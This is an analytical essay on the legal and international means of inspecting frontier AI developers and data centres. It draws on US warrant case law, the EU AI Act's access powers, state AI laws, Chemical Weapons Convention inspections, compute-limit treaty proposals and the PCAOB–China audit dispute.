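On 11 September 1975, a federal safety inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing company in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked to see a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow refused to let him into the employees' working area. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Barlow by five votes to three, even though Congress had authorised such inspections without mentioning warrants.

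The decision still left inspectors considerable power. The agency could get a warrant without evidence of a violation, as long as it showed that it had chosen the business under reasonable general standards. A judge could issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector could return by surprise. An inspector of AI firms who picked dates and server halls at random under a published scheme could probably meet this test.

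A second case created more room for inspections without a warrant. In 1982, police officers searched Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and found stolen vehicle parts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld the search because New York closely regulated junkyards, whose owners therefore had less reason to expect privacy. Even in a closely regulated industry, an inspection without a warrant has to meet three conditions:

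- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law adequately replaces a warrant by telling owners to expect periodic inspections for specific purposes, and by limiting their time, place and scope.

In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court refused to apply the warrant exception from *New York v. Burger* under the state's own constitution. A state inspector in New York might therefore need a warrant where a federal inspector would not.

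The third case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), concerned hotel records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep details of their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the records on demand, by five votes to four, because the law gave owners no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the request before they faced a penalty for refusing it.

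The city argued that this delay would let hotels falsify their records. The Court answered that officers could get a warrant without notifying the hotel or, if they reasonably suspected tampering, guard the register until a hearing. It also left the duty to keep records in place.

This reasoning fits scheduling logs well. If a law required daily hashes of the logs, a developer could contest a demand for the logs themselves in court, and no officer would need to guard them as with the register, because the hashes would reveal any later changes. Technicians could still remove chips during the hearing, so an inspector who wanted to count the chips would need a surprise warrant.

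### Whether AI developers are a closely regulated industry

By the time of *Patel*, the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Developers could argue that they resemble hotels. The majority in *Patel* observed that hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous", although criminals can misuse almost any business. It also concluded that general rules on licences, taxes and hygiene did not make hotels closely regulated.

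The government's best reply would be that an industry doesn't have to be old to qualify. In *Donovan v. Dewey*, a 1981 case about mines and quarries, the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether an industry qualifies depends on how pervasive and regular its federal regulation is. The Court cited nuclear power as a new industry whose dangers might justify warrantless inspections. A frontier developer whose models can attack computer systems looks more like a nuclear operator than a hotel, though the danger is less well established than that of nuclear power.

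Lower courts have to decide where other industries fall. The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists factors that a federal appeals court used in 2024 in a challenge to Kansas's inspections of licensed animal businesses. They include the history of inspections without a warrant, how extensive the rules are, and whether similar rules exist elsewhere. The case for inspecting frontier AI developers without a warrant is weak on the first factor, because American officials have no tradition of entering their offices. It is somewhat stronger on the others now that several states have passed laws, but those laws mostly require plans and reports.

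The Fourth Amendment exception for closely regulated industries may be growing. Maine requires lobster boats to carry GPS trackers that run around the clock, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule. Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limited government, asked the Supreme Court to take up the case and complained that lower courts could now find nearly any industry closely regulated. If courts accept constant tracking of a fishing boat, they might accept a permanent meter on a training cluster. But in 2023 another appeals court struck down a tracking rule for charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico, mainly because the statute did not authorise it. The court also raised doubts about the rule under the Fourth Amendment.

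Under the law as of late 2026, AI developers probably aren't regulated closely enough for the government to inspect them without a warrant. A federal law that licensed frontier developers, set detailed safety and record-keeping duties, and scheduled regular inspections could change that. An inspection clause alone would be a weak basis, because the inspections would be the only close regulation available to justify them. The government could make a strong case that it needs to enter without a warrant, because a firm can delete a log in seconds, but that need would shrink as its scheme of sealed records got stronger.

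### Records and keys held by cloud operators

An American inspector might avoid some of these limits by going to the cloud operator. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the doctrine probably covers measurements such as how much computing power a customer used and for how long, but not the customer's encrypted data.

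A government could probably require a cloud operator to report that a customer used 20,000 chips for 60 days. If it required the operator to read the customer's training data to find out what the model could do, the operator would be searching on the government's behalf, and the customer could object. The operator may also be unable to read the data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data, and some services are designed so that the operator cannot read it even while the chips process it.

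Lu also argues that forcing operators to write software that breaks their own encryption would violate the First Amendment, because code is a form of expression and the government can't compel speech. That argument is less certain, since a court might treat the software as a technical safeguard. An inspector can avoid the problem by getting the chip-hours from the operator and demanding the code and data from the developer, who holds the keys.

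### What current AI laws grant

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission enforce rules for developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, using its own staff or independent experts. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

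Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations such as refusing access or supplying false information. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million. That equals the cost of leaving the 100,000 chips in the earlier example idle for about 290 days, so few developers would refuse access just to save time.

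None of these articles allows officials to enter a building. Such a power could resemble the one in competition law, which lets Commission officials search a company's offices and seal its rooms. In 2008 the Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides an indirect route to inspections. It gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over AI systems that a developer builds on its own models, and such authorities can inspect premises unannounced. This could help officials investigate a chatbot, but it isn't a general right to inspect a training run.

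The Commission could still check some claims remotely. Developers must document how much compute they used, so the Commission could demand logs to check the figure. But the Act does not cap compute or require pauses, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. A model that a developer keeps for itself may therefore not be covered. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, too recently to know how it will use them.

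American states have so far relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, the same as the cost of 12 hours of idle hardware in the earlier example. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. The states' attorneys general can use their ordinary powers to demand documents, but they first need a reason to suspect a violation.

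Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law, requires annual audits by independent third parties to determine whether developers follow their stated safety protocols. Such an audit could verify a compute limit or a pause only if the developer had written one into its protocols, so vague protocols would leave auditors less to check. The audits have no track record yet.

Brundage and colleagues warn that under any such requirement, companies may shop around for a favourable auditor. They recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want auditors to set their own criteria rather than only confirm that a company followed the approach it chose. Without protections like these, the Illinois audits will provide little more than the companies' own statements.

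### The case against mandatory inspection

One objection is that inspectors could spend their time enforcing the wrong rule. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that training compute is a poor measure of danger and will become harder to define. The law has to specify whether repeated work counts twice if a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and whether to count the compute that another model used to generate the training data. Firms would have a reason to exploit such ambiguities, and regulators might respond by auditing firms' training practices at great expense without making anyone safer.

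This is a good argument against using a compute threshold to decide which models are dangerous. It is weaker when a firm has promised to limit its compute, because the amount of compute is then what needs verifying. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate firms according to something like their total spending on research or compute. They think perhaps five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Such a law could still include access rights, and it would cover the reinforcement learning runs that a pre-training threshold would miss.

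Firms can also object that an inspection takes their property. xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. According to Lawfare, xAI argued that this information was a trade secret and that forcing a company to reveal it was a "taking", for which the Constitution requires compensation. The argument is weaker against a confidential inspection, because a secret keeps most of its value if only a few inspectors learn it and they must keep it confidential. The argument would become much stronger if an inspector leaked the secret.

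A third worry is that a government might inspect a firm to punish it. The majority in *Patel* warned that officers could use searches on demand as a pretext to harass hotel owners. AI developers have reason to worry about this too, since they depend on the same government for export licences and contracts. Review by a judge, random selection and a published purpose for each inspection would all make harassment harder.

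Compulsory inspection might also make firms less open. Engineers may write down fewer doubts if a regulator could read them, and a firm may stop inviting evaluators once it has to admit auditors. An American company can't refuse to produce records because they would incriminate it, but an employee can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them personally. Interviews could therefore yield less information under a law with criminal penalties than under a voluntary contract.

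These objections are better reasons to limit inspection than to rule it out. They are strongest against broad powers to search for anything suspicious and weakest against a duty to keep sealed records that prove a specific claim. Governments would also need staff who understand the records. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, whose conclusions a regulator could check.

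### Foreign inspectors in private chemical plants

Private firms already admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the years before the pandemic, the OPCW planned about 240 routine inspections of industrial sites a year. The treaty binds the state, so the state has to make sure firms let inspectors in. A 1998 implementing law sets out how this works in the United States.

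1. The OPCW notifies the American government of a routine inspection, usually between two and five days ahead, depending on the type of plant.
2. The government notifies the owner and asks for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none.
3. If the owner refuses, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant, explaining how the OPCW selected the plant.
4. Government officials accompany the international inspectors, and managed access protects the firm's secrets.
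5. An owner who still willfully blocks an authorised inspection breaks the law.

The procedure preserves the owner's rights under *Barlow's* without letting the owner veto the inspection. The law also excludes pricing, personnel and research data from inspections, with limited exceptions, and lets a firm sue the American government for damage that international inspectors cause. An AI law could copy the right to sue but not the exclusion of research data, because a training record is almost entirely research data.

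The American law requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection without the owner's consent. The evidence would probably have to come from the accusing state, which might not want to show its intelligence to an American judge. The law therefore makes a plant under suspicion harder to inspect than one due for a routine visit.

The President may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Convention gives a state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so using this exception could put the United States in breach of the treaty. Other governments could then claim the same privilege. No challenge inspection has yet tested either rule.

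### Foreign inspectors in private data centres

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and challenge inspections would help find hidden chips.

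The 16-chip limit would make large secret runs impractical. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But they could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so the treaty could not reliably detect every run that needs approval.

The limit would also cover far more sites than those of the few frontier firms. A university laboratory with three servers of eight chips each would have to move them to a monitored facility or accept monitoring. In the United States, each owner could refuse consent and require the government to get a warrant. The treaty could not remove that right, because the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements do not override the Constitution.

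Licensing could reduce the number of warrants inspectors need. A buyer of more than 16 chips could agree to inspections as a condition of the licence, much as federally licensed gun dealers know that officials will check their records. Courts would probably accept this more readily for large data centres than for small laboratories, where the danger is less obvious. Inspectors who stay permanently would need clear limits on the rooms and records they may see, since a warrant for one visit would not cover a permanent presence.

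The national security exception could weaken inspections more than the warrants. A large data centre is much more likely than a chemical plant to host classified work alongside commercial work. If the President could close any such building to inspectors, China could do the same, and both would probably close the ones that matter most. The treaty would have to require another way of checking closed sites, and treat any site without one as unverified.

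Belfield proposes a more gradual approach, in which national regulators would inspect data centres at home and an international agency would monitor the national systems. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Foreign inspectors would enter fewer private buildings, and firms would mostly deal with officials subject to their own country's courts. But a government could help its own firms cheat. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to be able to verify compliance independently, because neither would trust the other's regulator.

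Domestic inspectors are a reasonable choice for checking a firm's promises to the public in its own country. In verification between rival states, domestic inspectors could prepare the evidence and enforce access, but foreign inspectors would still have to choose the samples and control some of the sensors.

### American inspectors and China's audit firms

A firm can also face a demand for access that its own government forbids it to meet. A 2002 American law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Foreign audit firms must open their files too. China refused to let the board inspect firms there, citing sovereignty and state secrets, and it restricted what auditors could send abroad, so audit firms in China could not obey both governments.

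The United States first put pressure on the firms. In January 2014, an administrative judge at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission ordered a six-month ban on the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for failing to hand over documents. The ban never took effect. In 2015, each affiliate paid $500,000 in a settlement that set up a procedure for obtaining documents in particular investigations, but the PCAOB still had no regular inspections.

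In April 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, revealed that staff had invented about $300 million in sales. That December, Congress passed a law to remove companies from American exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors for three consecutive years. More than 200 Chinese companies now faced a deadline after which they could lose access to American investors. In April 2022, China proposed dropping a rule that its own regulators should lead on-site inspections.

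The PCAOB and China signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting China, see complete audit files, and interview staff. Inspectors could view some sensitive data but not copy it. That autumn, more than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. In December, the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In May 2023, it published reports of serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

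China very probably conceded because of the threat of delisting, since it had refused for more than a decade and gave way shortly before the first removals could begin. Pressure on the audit firms had achieved much less because they could not change Chinese law. The delisting law worked by making refusal harmful to the government that had forbidden compliance, and that government could still avoid the harm by granting access. In late 2022, Congress shortened the period before delisting to two years, so the threat remained after the first inspections.

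China also limited what it gave up. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They did not give the inspections as their reason, but the board would not be able to inspect future audits of some of China's most sensitive companies after they left. The inspectors also depended on audit files that the firms had to keep for years, whereas a developer could delete a training log long before two governments finished negotiating.

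A similar threat against an AI developer might be to cut off its chips, foreign customers or capital. It would work only if the developer's government cared more about losing those than about keeping the training run secret. A government might allow inspection of a company that sells chatbots but refuse it for one that also works for the army, just as China opened the audit files of internet companies while its state oil companies left the exchange. An inspector who relies on the developer's consent should therefore get written permission from its government before the run begins, covering the logs, the checkpoints and which staff may speak.
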